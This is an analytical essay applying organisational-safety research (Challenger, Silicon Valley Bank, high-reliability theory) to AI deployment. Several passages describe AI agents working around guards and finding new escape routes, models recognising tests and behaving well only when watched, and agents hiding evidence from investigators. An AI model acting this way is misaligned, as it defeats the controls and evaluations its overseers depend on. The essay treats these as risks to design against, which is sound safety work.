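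The shuttle had flown 24 times before without a disaster, which by the rule of three is compatible with a risk of about 12% per flight. None of those flights had taken off in such cold weather, so they were even weaker evidence that this launch would be safe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed it was safe, which makes the process hard to stop because there may be no dishonest person to catch.

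Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies show all four of the mechanisms behind this drift. The companies are under pressure to release products, and they treat past releases without disaster as evidence of safety. Their internal divisions keep warnings from reaching the people who decide. Outside oversight is weak, and companies mostly set and enforce their own rules. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX was similar in this last respect, because Boeing employees did much of the safety work for the US regulator.

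Some of this fits events in 2026, such as AISI continuing to accept open internet access as its models became stronger. But Barkett and colleagues concede that the same evidence is consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test, in which a company that revises its safety policy after new safety findings is probably learning, while one that revises it after a rival's release is probably drifting. Researchers could run this test on published policies, although the field is so busy that a new finding and a rival's release may well come in the same week, making it hard to tell which prompted the revision.

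Barkett and colleagues also chose three organisations that had disasters, which is the high-reliability school's flaw in reverse. Many other organisations probably bend rules for years without an accident and are never studied. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) dispute that disasters are freak accidents. They argue that in famous past cases people knew of the dangers beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. If they are right, unforeseeable interactions cause fewer disasters than Perrow's theory suggests.

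One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test that revealed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen. Similarly, the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists being unwilling or unable to act decisively on credible warnings among the failings of Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima disaster.

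Kroll and colleagues list six "unlearned lessons" and find a parallel in AI for each:

| Lesson | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Teams treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Companies race each other and ship unfinished products |
| Bad news does not travel | Lawyers and publicists handle research on harm |
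| Safe components do not make a safe system | Teams rely on filters instead of governing the whole system |
| Blame moves down to operators | Suppliers expect a "human in the loop" to catch every error |

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Suppose a company receives 200 internal warnings a year and one of them is about a problem that goes on to cause a disaster. Investigators will later find that warning and ask why managers ignored it, but the managers had to pick it out from 199 others. An engineer may also know about a danger that nobody with the power to act has heard of. Kroll and colleagues recognise this in the case of Challenger. They also describe Chernobyl partly as an unforeseen interaction between parts that worked, which is close to Perrow's view.

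Even if only half of serious accidents come with a usable warning, a company that acts on warnings can still prevent many of them. Kroll and colleagues doubt that appointing an official critic is enough, because staged dissent has had limited effect in experiments on teams. They think it matters more whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Their best example from software is the error budget. Managers can usually still override it, but in a well-run company doing so is awkward and leads to a written review.

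### Applying the methods to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* treats AI as one more complex technology and rejects the idea of risk "from AI" as such. There are at least five reasons to doubt that methods from aircraft carriers and hospitals will transfer to AI so easily.

AI changes much faster than carrier aviation, in which Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) names constant updates to data and models as one of the ways AI differs from other technologies. Kroll and colleagues reasonably answer that large web services also change all the time, yet site reliability engineering keeps them very dependable. But engineers on those services learn from small failures that they can reverse. They even plan for "the right amount" of failure, which for a catastrophe is zero. Web services are therefore good evidence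 that a refund agent can stay reliable through frequent updates, but much weaker evidence about systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

Many organisations also depend on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If their failures are independent, about ten shops fail, at different times. If every failure comes from the shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but an emergency that hits everyone at once is much harder to handle. Careful management at any one shop would not prevent it. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a popular security program in 2024, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

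On the other hand, a shared model lets one supplier repair a fault for every customer and learn from all their reports. Airlines benefit in the same way when many of them fly the same aircraft. For this to work with AI, the supplier has to receive those reports and release its updates in stages. Customers who use the model for dangerous tasks should also keep a way to do them without it.

The third difficulty is that nobody has a good theory of how AI models fail. High-reliability organisations knew their technology almost completely, but according to MITRE, even a model's designers may not know which factors drive its outputs. Engineers can partly get around this by limiting what a model is able to do, which doesn't require understanding it, as with the guard on the retailer's file store. This works less well when the dangerous output is information or advice, because restricting that channel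 would also restrict useful answers.

Competition makes it expensive to put safety first. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline, which emphasised the schedule whatever managers said about safety. The National Academies cite Alcoa as a counterexample. The aluminium company achieved a remarkable record of safety and profit under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. Alcoa proves that a company can achieve both, but it is another case chosen for its success, and a single company can't show how often this happens. Rules that bind all competitors would make it less expensive to put safety first.

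The last objection is the most serious. Reliability statistics treat failures as chance events, but an AI agent may cause harm in pursuit of a goal, and may work around whatever is in its way. If a guard stops 99.9% of attempts, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. An agent that learns from each attempt has a better chance. After OpenAI closed one escape route in July 2026, its agents found another.

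Tests also lose value if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model shows no misconduct in 3,000 tests. If the tests resemble real use, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the rate of misconduct. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 count, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, the results give no information about how it behaves at other times. Blameless review also assumes, as Kroll and colleagues state openly, that the people running a system are acting in good faith. An investigator can't assume this about an agent that may have hidden evidence.

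The best reply is that organisations already deal with purposeful wrongdoing. Banks require two people to approve a large transfer because one of them might be a thief, and security engineers plan for an intelligent attacker instead of an average one. Hazard analysis can also cover deliberate misbehaviour, since a rule that the agent must never reach the payment system applies whatever its reason for trying. These defences work as long as the agent can't outwit the people and software that enforce them. METR's view that the risk was low in 2026 rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so this reply may weaken as models improve.

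### Agents organised like firms

The bank's rule could also apply among AI agents. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) propose designing groups of agents using ideas from research on human organisations. A single agent that chooses among many tools has to be very capable, which they think makes misaligned behaviour more likely. A designer could instead divide the work among specialist agents that each have less power.

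In medicine, AI agents can divide work in two ways. They can represent different fields, as when a cardiologist and a radiologist discuss a patient, or each can handle one step of a fixed procedure. The first makes it easier to bring in the right expertise, and the second makes it easier to trace errors and enforce rules. For refunds, the second seems better. One agent could summarise the customer's message, another could compare the claim with the policy, and a third could pay only an approved amount. A manipulative message would never reach the agent that pays, though a false summary could still mislead the other two agents.

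Xian and colleagues caution that agents differ from employees. Agents keep to their roles less consistently over long exchanges, and their incentives are set by a designer rather than an employment contract. More agents also require more coordination. Five agents form 10 pairs that can misunderstand each other, and 20 form 190, the kind of growth in complexity that worried Perrow.

They define an organisational principle H as constructive if it gives a system S better average performance R over a set of tasks than a baseline principle H₀:

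E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

As with the safety score from Rabanser and colleagues, an average can hide the failures that matter most. A new structure that raises correct refunds from 95% to 97% but increases privacy breaches from one to five in 10,000 requests could count as constructive unless R penalises breaches heavily. Xian and colleagues call their accounts preliminary. The retailer could test the idea by giving a single agent and a group of three the same 2,000 past requests and several thousand attempts to trick them into opening the wrong file. It would count the breaches separately.
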